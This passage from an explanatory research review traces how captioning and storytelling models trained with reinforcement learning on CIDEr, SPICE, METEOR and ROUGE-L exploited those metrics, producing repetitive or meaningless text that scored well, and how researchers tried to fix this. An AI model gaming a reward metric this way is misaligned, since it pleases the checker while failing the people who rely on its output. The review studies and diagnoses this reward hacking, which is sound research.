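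Suppose a ten-word caption matches five words of a ten-word reference, in two unbroken runs of words. Precision and recall are both 0.5, and the score is 0.25. If the caption gains ten more words and two of them match, neither next to another match, precision drops to 0.35 but recall rises to 0.7. The score rises to 0.28, although eight of the ten new words are wrong.

The penalty for scattered matches is also mild. With these constants, breaking every run of four matched words into single words lowers a caption's score by only 27%. BLEU-4 would give the same caption a zero, since it would share no four-word sequence with the reference.

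Denkowski and Lavie saw the consequences in machine translation five years before SCST. They tuned an Urdu-to-English system to maximise versions of METEOR with different constants, then scored the translations with other metrics. On news text, the results got worse as the weight on recall increased.

| Version of METEOR used for training | Weight on recall | BLEU | Edits needed per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
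| Fitted to human rankings | 0.85 | 19.3 | 94.6 |
| Fitted to ratings of adequacy | 0.75 | 22.9 | 77.3 |
| Balanced by hand, for training | 0.50 | 24.9 | 69.5 |
| Fitted to the amount of human correction | 0.40 | 25.2 | 66.7 |

The last column counts the changes needed to turn the translation into the reference. Translations from a system trained on BLEU needed 72.5. Denkowski and Lavie wrote that a metric biased towards recall steers the search toward "pathological translations", and they recommended the balanced version for training. In the example above, the balanced version lowers the padded caption's score from 0.40 to 0.33.

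The four versions differ in more than the recall weight, but Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) changed only that weight in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*. In their Chinese-to-English system, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 cut the edits per 100 words from 84.7 to 74.9 and raised BLEU-4 from 30.0 to 32.0. The high recall weight is therefore the likely cause in captioning as well, although Rennie and colleagues did not publish any captions from their METEOR model that would confirm it.

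### SPICE and repeated phrases

Liu and colleagues trained a model on SPICE alone, which had looked like a much better reward than CIDEr because it agreed far more closely with human judgments. The model wrote long, detailed and ungrammatical captions. For a picture of a fire truck, it began with "a red double decker bus on a city street" and continued "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". The four SPICE-trained captions printed in the paper are all exactly 30 words long, the length at which Liu and colleagues cut captions off, so the model would probably have gone on.

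The SPICE formula explains much of this. The parser turns a caption into tuples. An object is a tuple of one, such as (bus), an attribute is a tuple of two, such as (bus, red), and a relation is a tuple of three, such as (bus, on, street). SPICE pools the tuples from all the references for a picture. If the pool holds N tuples and the caption has C, of which M match, then precision is M/C, recall is M/N, and their harmonic mean is

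SPICE = 2M / (C + N)

The tuples form a set, so repeating a statement adds nothing to C and incurs no penalty. Anderson and colleagues chose this design so that a wrong count would be only one error. Earlier scene graphs listed every dog in a picture separately, whereas SPICE has one entry for "dog" and treats the number as an attribute.

Guessing can also raise a caption's SPICE score, even when most of the guesses are wrong. Suppose the references contain 25 tuples and a caption has five, three of which match. SPICE is 6/30, or 0.20. If another phrase adds five new tuples and only one matches, SPICE rises to 8/35, or 0.23. In general, a new tuple raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching exceeds half the current score. A supervised model in *Meta Learning for Image Captioning* (Li, Chen and Liu, 2019) had an average SPICE of 0.203, so a one-in-ten chance is about enough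 for a typical caption.

These two properties may explain the form the captions took. Once a caption has mentioned a bus and a street, it can reuse them in new relations, such as "a street with a bus" or "a bus in front of a bus". Each relation is another chance to match a tuple, and repeating words carries no penalty.

Grammar affects a SPICE score only when it affects the parser's output. Anderson and colleagues foresaw that a system could game the metric by listing objects, attributes and relations without regard for syntax. They suggested that users worried about this could add a fluency score, such as surprisal, which measures how improbable a sentence is under a language model. They left it out of SPICE to keep the metric simple. Ten years later, *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still scores descriptions with SPICE and gives the same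 warning about fluency.

CIDEr is not a strong check on grammar either. *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018) tested metrics on human captions damaged by, for example, shuffling the words or replacing some at random. CIDEr and SPICE did well when the wrong caption was a fluent one from a similar picture, but did worse when the sentence structure was faulty.

### SPIDEr and its rater study

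Liu and colleagues explained the failure with their two criteria for a metric, that good captions should score high and that high-scoring captions should be good. They judged that SPICE met the first criterion but not the second. To fix this, they added CIDEr to SPICE with equal weight and called the sum SPIDEr. They intended SPICE to keep the captions faithful to the picture and CIDEr to keep them fluent.

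They argued that SPIDEr meets the first criterion automatically because both of its parts, SPICE and CIDEr, do. This overstates how well CIDEr meets it, since human captions scored lower on CIDEr than the best machine captions did. They tested the second criterion in a study with human raters, since only people can judge whether SPIDEr meets it.

CIDEr removes the incentive for endless captions. Under CIDEr-D's length penalty, a 30-word caption keeps less than 1% of its score against a ten-word reference. CIDEr also contributes more than SPICE to the sum of the two metrics, with scores of about 1.0 and 0.2 respectively for these models. Liu and colleagues found that giving SPICE more weight raised SPICE slightly and lowered all the standard metrics.

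One model was trained on SPIDEr and another on a weighted sum of the standard metrics BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE-L, in which each had roughly the same influence. On the COCO server, the model trained on the weighted sum beat the SPIDEr model on every metric, with 101.3 against 100.0 on CIDEr and 25.7 against 25.1 on METEOR.

For the rater study, Liu and colleagues took 492 pictures from the COCO test set and had three experienced raters judge each caption as excellent, good, okay or bad, with the majority deciding the rating. A caption was bad if it missed the main content of the picture or described things that were obviously not there. The researchers mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing errors, so they counted how many captions were "not bad".

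The model trained with cross-entropy got "not bad" ratings for 38% of its captions. The model trained on the standard mix did better (p = 0.003), and the SPIDEr model beat that by four percentage points (p = 0.014) and earned more "excellent" ratings. All the models stayed far below human captions, 87% of which were rated "not bad" in a separate check on 505 pictures. For the picture of the fire truck, the standard-mix model wrote "a red bus driving down a city street", while the SPIDEr model correctly wrote that a red fire truck was on the street.

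The model optimized for SPIDEr had lower COCO scores but better captions. Someone who looked only at the standard metrics would have wrongly concluded that SPIDEr made the captions worse, and would have missed the "with a" endings.

Four points is a modest lead, however, and the abstract's claim that raters "strongly preferred" the SPIDEr captions to those from training on the COCO metrics overstates it. Liu and colleagues also left out the SPICE-only model because its captions were visibly poor, and they did not have anyone rate the CIDEr-only model. The study therefore can't show how much SPICE adds to CIDEr.

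Li and colleagues later used automatic scores to measure the effect of adding SPICE to a CIDEr reward. Their model scored 120.9 on CIDEr and 21.0 on SPICE with CIDEr alone as the reward, and 120.4 and 21.3 with the sum of the two.

### Reward hacking as a diagnosis

Li and colleagues called these failures reward hacking and gave examples of broken captions that scored higher on CIDEr than captions written by people. The caption "A bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a" scored 1.80, while a person's caption mentioning a modern-looking bathroom with a toilet and a sink scored 1.05.

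They expected SPICE to discourage such endings, because the parser would read an ending as a relation that matches nothing in the references. But they also noted that SPICE can be hacked through repetition. Their examples suggest that combining the metrics doesn't eliminate bad endings either, since the model they trained on CIDEr plus SPICE still produced "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a". Researchers later tried a similar approach in RLHF, combining reward models into ensembles in the hope that their flaws would not overlap.

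Li and colleagues doubted that anyone could design a metric that covers every aspect of a good caption, so they proposed keeping human captions in the training loop. The simple way to do this is to add the supervised loss to the reinforcement learning loss, but they argued that this updates the model in a direction that is best for neither loss, and they used a different method.

1. From the current parameters, take a trial step that makes the human captions more likely, and captions of other pictures less likely.
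2. From the same starting point, take a separate trial step that raises the reward, CIDEr plus SPICE.
3. Measure the loss for each task after its own trial step, and update the original parameters to reduce both, with a weight of 0.1 on the supervised loss.

This model scored 121.0 on CIDEr and 21.7 on SPICE. Simply adding the losses gave 119.3 and 21.2, slightly worse than reinforcement learning alone. For the bathroom picture, the new model finished its sentence with "and a shower", which was correct and raised the reward from 1.76 to 2.46.

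This is weak evidence against reward hacking. Li and colleagues did not count the bad endings before and after, and they had no human ratings. Their main results are gains on the two metrics they had criticized as hackable, although SPICE scores did improve for objects and relations in particular.

### Nonsense in visual storytelling

The most extreme outputs came from visual storytelling, in which a model writes a short story about five photographs from an album. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) used a dataset of about 10,000 Flickr albums in which people had written five reference stories for the same photographs. They trained a model first with cross-entropy and then with a policy gradient, using one metric at a time as the reward.

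| Training | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 62.3 | 13.7 |
| On METEOR | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 | 68.1 | 6.8 |
| On ROUGE-L | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 | 58.1 | 0 |
| On BLEU | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 | 62.1 | 13.9 |
| On CIDEr | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 | 61.9 | 13.8 |
| On a learned reward | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.4 | 63.8 | 14.1 |

Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 5.4 points, three times the gain on COCO, and reduced CIDEr to almost zero. One of the resulting stories opens with "We had a great time to have a lot of the." and soon continues with "The and it were to be the." Almost all of its words occur in any story. The model trained on ROUGE-L degenerated further, repeating a single string of function words and full stops that begins "we the was a".

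Both outputs are consistent with how the metrics are calculated. METEOR rewards individual word matches and deducts little when they are scattered. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matched words, so a chain of articles, conjunctions and full stops can be matched in order in almost any story. CIDEr gives such words almost no weight, and no reference contains them as an unbroken sequence, so the chain's CIDEr score falls sharply.

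The table also shows that this easy warning sign depends on the choice of the second metric. For the model trained on METEOR, BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L both rose, but CIDEr fell, and BLEU-4, which also counts longer n-grams, dropped by half.

Training on BLEU or CIDEr caused no such collapse, but the model learned little. Training on CIDEr even lowered its CIDEr score slightly. Wang and colleagues found that a large share of the generated stories, including sensible ones, scored close to zero on BLEU-3 and CIDEr. In one example, a simple, coherent story about enjoying the food at a restaurant scored zero on BLEU-3 because the reference story praised the chicken, greens and fruit in different words. When good and bad stories both score near zero, sampled stories rarely differ much from the baseline, so the policy gradient provides little learning signal.

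### A reward learned from human stories

Wang and colleagues concluded that a fixed formula was inadequate and trained a second network to supply the reward. This reward model takes a sentence of the story and its photograph and returns a number, R. The method treats the probability that a person would write the story W as proportional to exp(R). Training alternates between the two networks.

- The reward model learns to give higher numbers to human stories and lower numbers to the ones the storytelling model is currently writing.
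- The storytelling model trains with a policy gradient in which each sampled story has the weight R(W) − log π(W) − b, where π(W) is the story's probability under the model and b is a baseline. The middle term favours stories that are still improbable, which discourages the model from settling on a few sentences.

METEOR doesn't change during training, so an exploit that works against it keeps working. With the learned reward here, if the storytelling model finds a meaningless sentence that gets a high reward, that sentence becomes a negative example in the next round and its reward falls. These new examples matter because *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* found that a learned caption score trained without damaged captions gave high marks to shuffled and random words.

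The learned reward raised the automatic scores only slightly. To find out whether the stories had improved, Wang and colleagues ran a kind of Turing test on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw a human story and a machine's story for the same photographs and had to pick the human one. Five workers judged each story, and each model was tested on 150 stories.

| Training | Took the machine's story for the human one | Picked correctly | Unsure |
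|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.4% | 71.7% | 5.9% |
| On BLEU | 23.4% | 67.9% | 8.7% |
| On CIDEr | 13.8% | 80.3% | 5.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.3% | 60.5% | 5.2% |
| On the learned reward | 38.4% | 54.2% | 7.4% |

The learned reward did best by a wide margin, but standard adversarial training achieved most of the same improvement over cross-entropy. That older method also trains a generator against a network that learns to spot its output. Training against a network that keeps learning seems to have mattered more than the details of the new method.

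CIDEr training barely changed the automatic scores, but its stories fooled fewer workers than those from cross-entropy training (13.8% against 22.4%). This suggests that the stories had become worse in a way that none of the metrics measured.

In a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, workers compared stories from the model trained on the learned reward with stories from each of the other models, and said which were more relevant, expressive and concrete. The CIDEr model lost these comparisons, but by less than the cross-entropy model did. On expressiveness, for example, workers preferred the CIDEr model's story 26.6% of the time and the cross-entropy model's story 18.8% of the time. If CIDEr training had simply made the stories worse, the CIDEr model should have lost by more. Its stories may have been easier to recognise as machine-written without being worse than the cross-entropy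 model's on the qualities the workers were asked about.

The learned reward is still a proxy because it measures how much a story resembles human ones, and a story can resemble them and still be wrong about the photographs. It also did not stop the model from overusing whatever is common in the training data. Men appeared about twice as often as women in the human stories and 3.4 times as often in the generated ones.

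### Why some metrics held up better

A metric's agreement with human judgment did not predict how well it would work as a training reward. Anderson and colleagues found that SPICE correlated best with human judgment, followed by METEOR and then CIDEr, while BLEU-4 had almost no correlation. But training on SPICE or METEOR made captions worse, while training on CIDEr or BLEU raised every score in the table by Rennie and colleagues.

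Four metrics are too few to establish a rule, but Cer and colleagues found something similar in translation. METEOR and translation edit rate, which counts the changes needed to reach the reference, both agreed well with people's judgments, but systems trained on either metric did particularly badly on other metrics. Human judges tended to prefer translations from systems trained on BLEU to those from systems trained on edit rate. Between BLEU and METEOR, their preference depended on the source language.

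Denkowski and Lavie's explanation is that researchers design evaluation metrics to rank the output of existing systems, most of which had been trained on BLEU. Such output rarely repeats a phrase five times or strings articles together, so a metric that ignores those faults still agrees with human judgments almost as well. A model trained on the metric can then commit them without lowering its score.

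A metric is harder to exploit if it penalises faults that nobody has made yet. CIDEr-D penalises unmatched n-grams, repetition and the wrong length. BLEU penalises wrong words and short captions, and both metrics compare sequences of up to four words. Cer and colleagues note that without the penalty for short output, training on BLEU would probably produce absurdly short translations. SPICE does not penalise repetition or bad grammar, and METEOR penalises padding and disordered words only weakly. Even CIDEr-D's longer list of penalties did not prevent the captions that end in "with a".

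How much training can change a model's output also matters. The translation systems of Cer and colleagues had only 14 or 16 adjustable weights, which limits how far training can push the output towards a flaw, while a captioning network can learn to change any word.

How much a model gains by describing the pictures better, rather than by exploiting the metric, also depends on the task. COCO captions are short, and the five people who describe a picture tend to name the same main objects, so a model can gain a lot of overlap by naming those objects correctly. Stories written about the same photographs overlap much less. For one set of photographs of two children, one person wrote about a brother and sister excited for their first day of school, and another about a brother who did not want to talk to his sister. The words such stories reliably share are function words, and the METEOR and ROUGE-L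 models learned to produce those. ROUGE-L had been a harmless reward on COCO. Training on METEOR lowered the CIDEr score by 11% on COCO and by 86% in storytelling, though the two experiments also used different networks and training set-ups.

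## Why did the captions become generic?

A caption can be complete, grammatical and true but contain little information. *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto, 2023) shows four photographs of boats, including one of small boats roped together at night and another of a row of boats at a dock. A Transformer trained with SCST gave all four the caption "a group of boats sitting in the water".

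Researchers have measured this blandness by counting the distinct words a model uses across a test set, comparing several captions sampled for one picture, and checking whether a caption identifies its picture among similar ones. Training on CIDEr narrowed the vocabulary and made the samples for a picture nearly identical. It had a smaller effect on how well captions identified their pictures, and that effect depended on the network.

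### Vocabulary, variety and telling pictures apart

Honda and colleagues compared two versions of each of three networks, one trained with cross-entropy alone and the other trained with SCST on CIDEr. Each model wrote one caption for each of 5,000 COCO test pictures. For each caption, a separate retrieval model ranked all 5,000 pictures by how well they matched it. Retrieval accuracy is the share of captions for which the right picture ranked first.

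| Network | Training | Distinct words | Distinct captions | CIDEr | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in | Cross-entropy | 689 | 2,845 | 110.7 | 19.0% |
| Att2in | SCST | 445 | 2,524 | 117.4 | 16.3% |
| UpDown | Cross-entropy | 878 | 3,126 | 109.2 | 21.8% |
| UpDown | SCST | 577 | 3,103 | 122.7 | 21.1% |
| Transformer | Cross-entropy | 935 | 3,599 | 112.2 | 26.5% |
| Transformer | SCST | 753 | 3,433 | 127.7 | 26.6% |

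All the models could choose from 9,487 words but used fewer than a tenth of them. SCST cut the number further, by about a third in Att2in and UpDown (two attention models) and by a fifth in the Transformer. Retrieval accuracy fell clearly only for Att2in. UpDown's drop was about the size of the sampling error, and the Transformer's accuracy did not fall. So a model can use fewer different words without getting worse at identifying pictures, perhaps because it also gets better at naming the main objects.

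Human evaluation gave a similar result. In *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, Luo, Price and colleagues (2018) showed workers a caption and two similar pictures and asked which picture it described. Five workers judged each of 1,000 pairs. At least four of the five chose correctly for 59% of captions from a cross-entropy model and 56% of captions from a CIDEr-trained model, compared with 19% expected from guessing. The three-point difference could be due to chance. The figure for human-written captions was 82%, even though nobody had asked the writers to distinguish their picture from others. Most of the gap between machine and human captions therefore existed before reinforcement learning began.

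Samples for the same picture lost much more variety. In *Better Captioning with Sequence-Level Exploration*, Chen and Jin (2020) sampled five captions for each picture and calculated the BLEU-4 of each against the other four. This score, which is 1 if all five are identical, averaged 0.06 after cross-entropy training and 0.81 after training on CIDEr. For a picture of two surfers, the CIDEr-trained model wrote "a couple of people standing in the ocean with surfboards" four times, and the fifth caption differed by one word.

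### How sampling narrows the vocabulary

Earlier researchers had noticed that SCST models used fewer distinct phrases but treated this as a curiosity. Honda and colleagues explained it by combining two findings from research on text generation.

1. Cross-entropy training produces a model that concentrates its probability on words that are frequent in the training captions.
2. SCST samples captions from this model, so rare words seldom come up.
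3. Only sampled captions receive a reward. A rare word that the model never samples gains nothing, however well it fits the picture.
4. Rewards make the sampled words more probable at the expense of all others, so later samples contain even fewer rare words.

The policy gradient's formula shows how strong the effect is. Averaged over samples, the update changes the raw score of word i in proportion to

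pᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)

where pᵢ is the word's current probability, Rᵢ is the average reward of captions that continue with it, and R̄ is the average reward over all continuations. A word's gain depends on how good it is, but also on how probable it already was.

In an invented example, the model has written "a group of boats" and assigns a probability of 0.60 to "sitting", 0.01 to "docked" and 0.39 to all other words together. Captions that continue with "sitting" score 1.0 on average, those with "docked" 1.3, and the rest 0.8, so the average reward R̄ is 0.925. The raw score of "sitting" rises by 0.60 × 0.075 = 0.045, twelve times the increase for "docked", which is 0.01 × 0.375 = 0.00375. With a step size of 1, and the other words treated as one, the probability of "sitting" rises to 0.62 while that of "docked" falls just below 0.01, even though "docked" has the highest reward.

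Once "sitting" has taken most of the probability from the weaker words, R̄ approaches 1.0 and the probability of "docked" starts to rise, but slowly. In practice the model may never sample "docked". With one sample per picture in each of 20 passes through the data, a word with a probability of 0.01 has only an 18% chance of being sampled even once for a given picture.

To test this explanation, Honda and colleagues sampled five captions for every training picture and sorted the words by how often people had used them. The most frequent words made up a far larger share of the SCST model's captions than of the cross-entropy model's or the human writers'.

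### Early signs of sharpening

Rennie and colleagues had already recorded signs of this when they introduced SCST. During training, they tracked entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The average log-probability per word, which they printed beside their sample captions, shows the change more concretely.

For a picture of a gull, an ensemble of attention models wrote "a white bird flying over a body of water" both before and after SCST. The average log-probability per word rose from −0.455 to −0.025, so a typical word's probability rose from 63% to 98%. The probability of the whole nine-word caption rose from under 2% to roughly 80%, which left the ensemble much less likely to write any other caption.

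Confidence also rose when the caption was wrong. For the picture of a red car in water, a simpler ensemble mentioned a boat both before and after SCST and left out the car. The typical word probability in its top caption rose from 43% to 88%.

Another sign was that beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial captions and picks the best at the end, added 3.1 CIDEr points to the simple model after cross-entropy training but nothing after SCST. Reinforcement learning probably leaves few good alternatives for the search to find. SCST's baseline, which specifically trains the model to do well with greedy decoding, is a less likely cause, because attention models trained with plain REINFORCE also gained only 0.3 points from beam search.

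### Expected reward is highest with one caption

The training objective doesn't reward variety, so better sampling would not have preserved it. The objective is the expected reward, Σ p(w) r(w), which is the average score of all possible captions, weighted by their probabilities. It is largest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring caption. Unless several captions tie, the ideal model therefore writes the same caption every time for a given image. The same is true of RLHF without its KL penalty.

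Chen and Jin describe this in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's captions that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct captions that the model can produce. They show that the expected reward, which does not measure recall, is a generalised form of precision in which the metric's score replaces a yes-or-no judgment of correctness.

The average CIDEr of randomly sampled captions rose from 74.2 after cross-entropy training to 114.6 after training on CIDEr, while the average for the top five captions from beam search rose only from 102.5 to 115.0. The improvement in expected reward therefore came more from producing fewer weak captions than from finding better ones.

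A user who needs only one caption for a picture loses nothing if the model always writes the same good one. Settling on one caption does harm when it leaves out what matters in the picture, and whether it does depends on the reward.

### The pull of consensus

CIDEr compares a caption with each reference and averages the results, so it favours details that most of the writers mentioned. Suppose four of five references read "a dog on a beach" and the fifth reads "a brown dog on a beach". If we score only word pairs, give "on a" a weight of 1 and every other pair a weight of 5, and ignore the small length penalty, "a dog on a beach" scores 9.2 out of 10. "A brown dog on a beach" scores 6.7, even if the dog is clearly brown, because adding "brown" creates two pairs that four references lack and removes the pair "a dog", which those four contain.

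Luo and colleagues found this pattern when they split SPICE scores by component. In their attention model, training on CIDEr raised the score for objects from 36.4 to 38.4 and for relations from 5.5 to 6.2, but lowered the score for colours from 11.8 to 7.2 and for sizes from 3.7 to 2.4. People who describe the same picture tend to name the same main objects but add different adjectives.

Examples in the appendix to Honda and colleagues' paper show how much CIDEr can penalise less common wording. For a picture of cows, "a herd of cows grazing in a field of grass" scored 172, while "a herd of cattle grazing on a dry grass field" scored 74. Two of the five references contained at least one of the rarer words. For another picture, "a dog laying on top of a couch" scored 133, while "a dog curled up asleep on a cushion" scored 39.

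Consensus and sharpening would both make a model prefer frequent words, so we can't tell from the shrinking vocabulary alone which was responsible. Comparisons between rewards suggest that both were. Honda and colleagues examined a model trained on a grammar score and a reward built from CLIP. Its captions were longer than those of its cross-entropy counterpart, but it used 952 distinct words, compared with 1,174. Consensus can't explain that drop, because the CLIP reward uses no references. *Describing like Humans* (Wang and Chan, 2019) found that models trained on CIDEr plus a retrieval reward used more distinct words than models trained on CIDEr alone, so the choice of reward also matters.

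### Mixing losses, or changing the temperature

Wang and Chan wanted to score variety and accuracy together. Their accuracy measure is the average CIDEr of ten captions generated for a picture. For variety they devised Self-CIDEr, which starts from a table of the CIDEr similarity between every pair of those captions. If the table's eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, and there are m captions, then

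diversity = −logₘ(√λ₁ / Σᵢ √λᵢ)

When all captions are identical, only the first eigenvalue is above zero, so the ratio is 1 and the diversity is 0. When no two captions share anything, the eigenvalues are equal, so the ratio is 1/m and the diversity is 1. The measure correlated at 0.62 with workers' ratings of the diversity of caption sets.

On these two measures, cross-entropy models had high diversity and low accuracy, while CIDEr-trained models had low diversity and high accuracy. Human captions were far more diverse than those of the CIDEr-trained models. To get models between these extremes, Wang and Chan added the CIDEr reward to the cross-entropy loss with a weight between 0 and 20. Higher weights raised accuracy and lowered diversity, and a weight of 5 came closest to the human captions. They argue that the CIDEr reward suppresses wrong words that a cross-entropy model sometimes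 samples, while the cross-entropy loss keeps the probability from collapsing onto a single caption.

A mixed loss requires a new training run for each balance between the two. Adjusting how a finished model picks its words would take less compute. Dividing the model's raw scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities flattens the distribution if T is above 1 and sharpens it if T is below 1. If training on CIDEr had only sharpened the distribution, a higher temperature should undo it.

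Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, found that a higher sampling temperature made the CIDEr-trained model's captions more varied, but they were less accurate than equally varied captions from a cross-entropy model. The same was true when they sampled only from the most probable words, and when they used beam search or a version of it that penalises similar captions. They found the same pattern on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs.

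They suspect that training on CIDEr leaves the model's word distribution with a high peak and a noisy tail. Training rarely samples the improbable words, so it does little to rank them sensibly, and a higher temperature brings up bad words along with good ones. Sampling only from the few most probable words helped the CIDEr-trained model more than other settings did, which fits this explanation, but the model still did worse than the one trained with cross-entropy.

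Their results also weaken the case for mixed losses. Sampling from an ordinary cross-entropy model at a temperature of 0.5 gave better sets of captions than the mixed-loss models did, judged by the best CIDEr score among five captions and by a version of SPICE that pools the content of all five. For a single caption, training on CIDEr still did better on the standard metrics. The same attention network scored 121.1 on CIDEr with that training and 110.9 without it.

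Honda and colleagues tried a similar change on their SCST models, dropping the least probable words at each step and sampling from the rest. This raised the number of distinct words Att2in used from 445 to only 475. The Transformer went from 753 to 1,053, more than its cross-entropy version had used, but its captions were hardly more informative, with retrieval accuracy rising only from 26.6% to 26.9%.

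### What the remedies cost in CIDEr

Several groups changed the training instead. Honda and colleagues compared many of these methods on the same networks. They took the results for the retrieval reward from an earlier paper.

| Training | Distinct words, Att2in | CIDEr, Att2in | Retrieval, Att2in | Distinct words, Transformer | CIDEr, Transformer | Retrieval, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
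| SCST | 445 | 117.4 | 16.3% | 753 | 127.7 | 26.6% |
| SCST mixed with cross-entropy | 700 | 111.7 | 19.1% | 1,083 | 123.8 | 27.3% |
| Retrieval reward | not given | 114.2 | 21.6% | not given | not given | not given |
| References weighted by entailment | 465 | 118.9 | 17.6% | 876 | 129.1 | 29.8% |
| SCST, then simple fine-tuning | 880 | 115.4 | 20.1% | 1,458 | 118.7 | 30.6% |
| SCST, then weighted fine-tuning | 1,197 | 104.3 | 20.6% | 1,776 | 103.1 | 32.5% |

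Honda and colleagues mixed cross-entropy into the reinforcement learning objective and chose the weighting with the best retrieval accuracy. For Att2in, this put 80% of the weight on cross-entropy, which lowered CIDEr by 5.7 points and left the model close to one trained on cross-entropy alone. For the Transformer, it put 20% of the weight on cross-entropy and lowered CIDEr by 3.9 points.

The entailment method keeps CIDEr as the reward but weights each reference by whether it implies the others, as a sentence about a red train implies one about a train. It raised retrieval accuracy without lowering CIDEr. But it barely enlarged Att2in's vocabulary, which again shows that a model can write more distinctive captions without using many more different words.

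### Retrieval rewards and repeated words

A more direct approach is to reward captions that identify their picture. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) proposed such a reward as a cure for captions that are "templated and generic", and Luo and colleagues developed one in the same year. They used a retrieval model that gives a similarity s(I, c) to any picture I and caption c. For each sampled caption, they computed the loss

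L = max over c′ of [0.2 + s(I, c′) − s(I, c)]₊ + max over I′ of [0.2 + s(I′, c) − s(I, c)]₊

where c′ and I′ are the captions and pictures of other examples in the same batch, and [x]₊ is x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero only if the caption and its picture match each other better than any wrong pairing, by a margin of at least 0.2. A caption such as "a large airplane is flying in the sky" fits many pictures equally well, so it incurs a loss. The reward was CIDEr − λL.

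With λ = 1, CIDEr on the test pictures rose slightly, from 126.0 to 127.7. The share of captions for which at least four of five workers picked the right picture rose from 56% to 62%. With λ = 10, that share reached 65%, but CIDEr dropped to 114.3. The number of distinct captions for 5,000 validation pictures rose from 2,640 to 4,471, and the SPICE score for colours returned to slightly above its level before training on CIDEr.

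The heavier weight also brought back repetition. For a picture of a plane in an evening sky, the model with λ = 1 produced "a plane flying in the sky with a sunset". With λ = 10, the caption began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset in the". The word "sunset" separates this picture from most others, and the retrieval model does not penalise repeating it. Wang and Chan saw the same problem when they gave a retrieval reward a large weight. Luo and colleagues had kept CIDEr in the reward because retrieval alone does not penalise bad grammar, but at λ = 10 CIDEr was no longer enough to prevent it.

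They also tested the captions on a second, separately trained retrieval model to check whether the captions exploited quirks of the first. The second model identified the right picture in 83.5% of pairs, compared with 83.7% for the first. This rules out quirks specific to the first model, but the two models had the same design, so repeated words could mislead both.

### Rewarding a varied set

The retrieval reward scores each caption separately, so it doesn't directly encourage different captions for the same picture. In *Better Captioning with Sequence-Level Exploration*, Chen and Jin first tried a standard remedy from reinforcement learning, a bonus for keeping the next-word probabilities spread out. It lowered the similarity between samples only from 0.81 to 0.80. They had chosen the bonus size that gave the best captioning performance, so a larger bonus might have reduced the similarity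 further but hurt performance.

They then rewarded differences between whole captions. The model sampled five captions per picture, and each earned one reward for its CIDEr score and another for sharing few word sequences with the others. Similarity fell to 0.68, still far above the 0.06 of cross-entropy training. The average CIDEr score of the samples rose from 114.6 to 115.9. Encouraging the model to explore seems to have helped it find slightly better captions.

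Wang and Chan (2019), in *Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process*, went further in rewarding the set as a whole. A determinantal point process is a probability model that favours sets whose members are both good and unlike one another. It scores a set by the determinant of a matrix with entries qᵢ sᵢⱼ qⱼ, where qᵢ is the quality of caption i, here its CIDEr against the references, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of captions i and j. For two captions the determinant is

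q₁² q₂² (1 − s₁₂²)

The determinant is zero if the two captions are identical (s₁₂ = 1), however good they are, or if either one is worthless. The method samples m captions and adjusts their probabilities to raise this score.

With a set size of m = 2, diversity on the Self-CIDEr measure was about 0.4, compared with 0.2 for SCST, and the average CIDEr of the samples was slightly higher. Larger sets gave more diversity but worse single captions. The CIDEr of the best caption from beam search fell from 122.2 at m = 2 to 112.4 at m = 7. For comparison, the mixed-loss models scored about 117 with CIDEr weights of 5, 10 and 20. A larger set is still better for someone who can choose among many captions. When only the best of 20 samples was counted for each picture, CIDEr rose from 156.3 at m = 2 to 170.0 at m = 5.

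### Fine-tuning on rare words

Honda and colleagues thought special rewards were unnecessary if the main problem was a lack of rare words. In models already trained with SCST, they froze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each word. They trained that layer for a single pass on human captions with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This took about seven minutes for the Transformer, compared with about 80 hours for its SCST training.

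With the simple version, both networks produced nearly twice as many distinct words as before, and considerably more than their cross-entropy counterparts. Since only the last layer had changed, the rest of the network must still have been encoding details that the SCST model left out of its captions.

The weighted version concentrates on the words SCST had suppressed. During fine-tuning, it multiplies the model's word probabilities by those of a frozen copy of the SCST model, rescales them to sum to 1, and applies the loss to the result. The loss is large when the frozen copy gives the word in the human caption a low probability, but when that probability is already high, the loss is small and the model changes little. The Transformer's vocabulary grew to 1,776 words, but its CIDEr score fell by almost 25 points, to below its level after cross-entropy training.

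To check whether the captions had become that much worse, Honda and colleagues had five workers rate them for each of 50 pictures. The new captions scored 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, against 4.42 for the SCST model's, and 4.84 for fluency, against 4.83. They scored 3.34 for characteristic detail, where 3 meant the same amount as the SCST caption. Fifty pictures are too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy, but the ratings show no sign of one as large as the fall in CIDEr. Much of that fall probably came from correct words that were not in the references.

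Favouring rare words can also make captions less specific, because some rare words are general. For one picture, the SCST model wrote "a sheep laying on the grass in a field" before fine-tuning and "an animal that is laying down on some grass" afterwards.

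## Did training on CIDEr make captions less true to the image?

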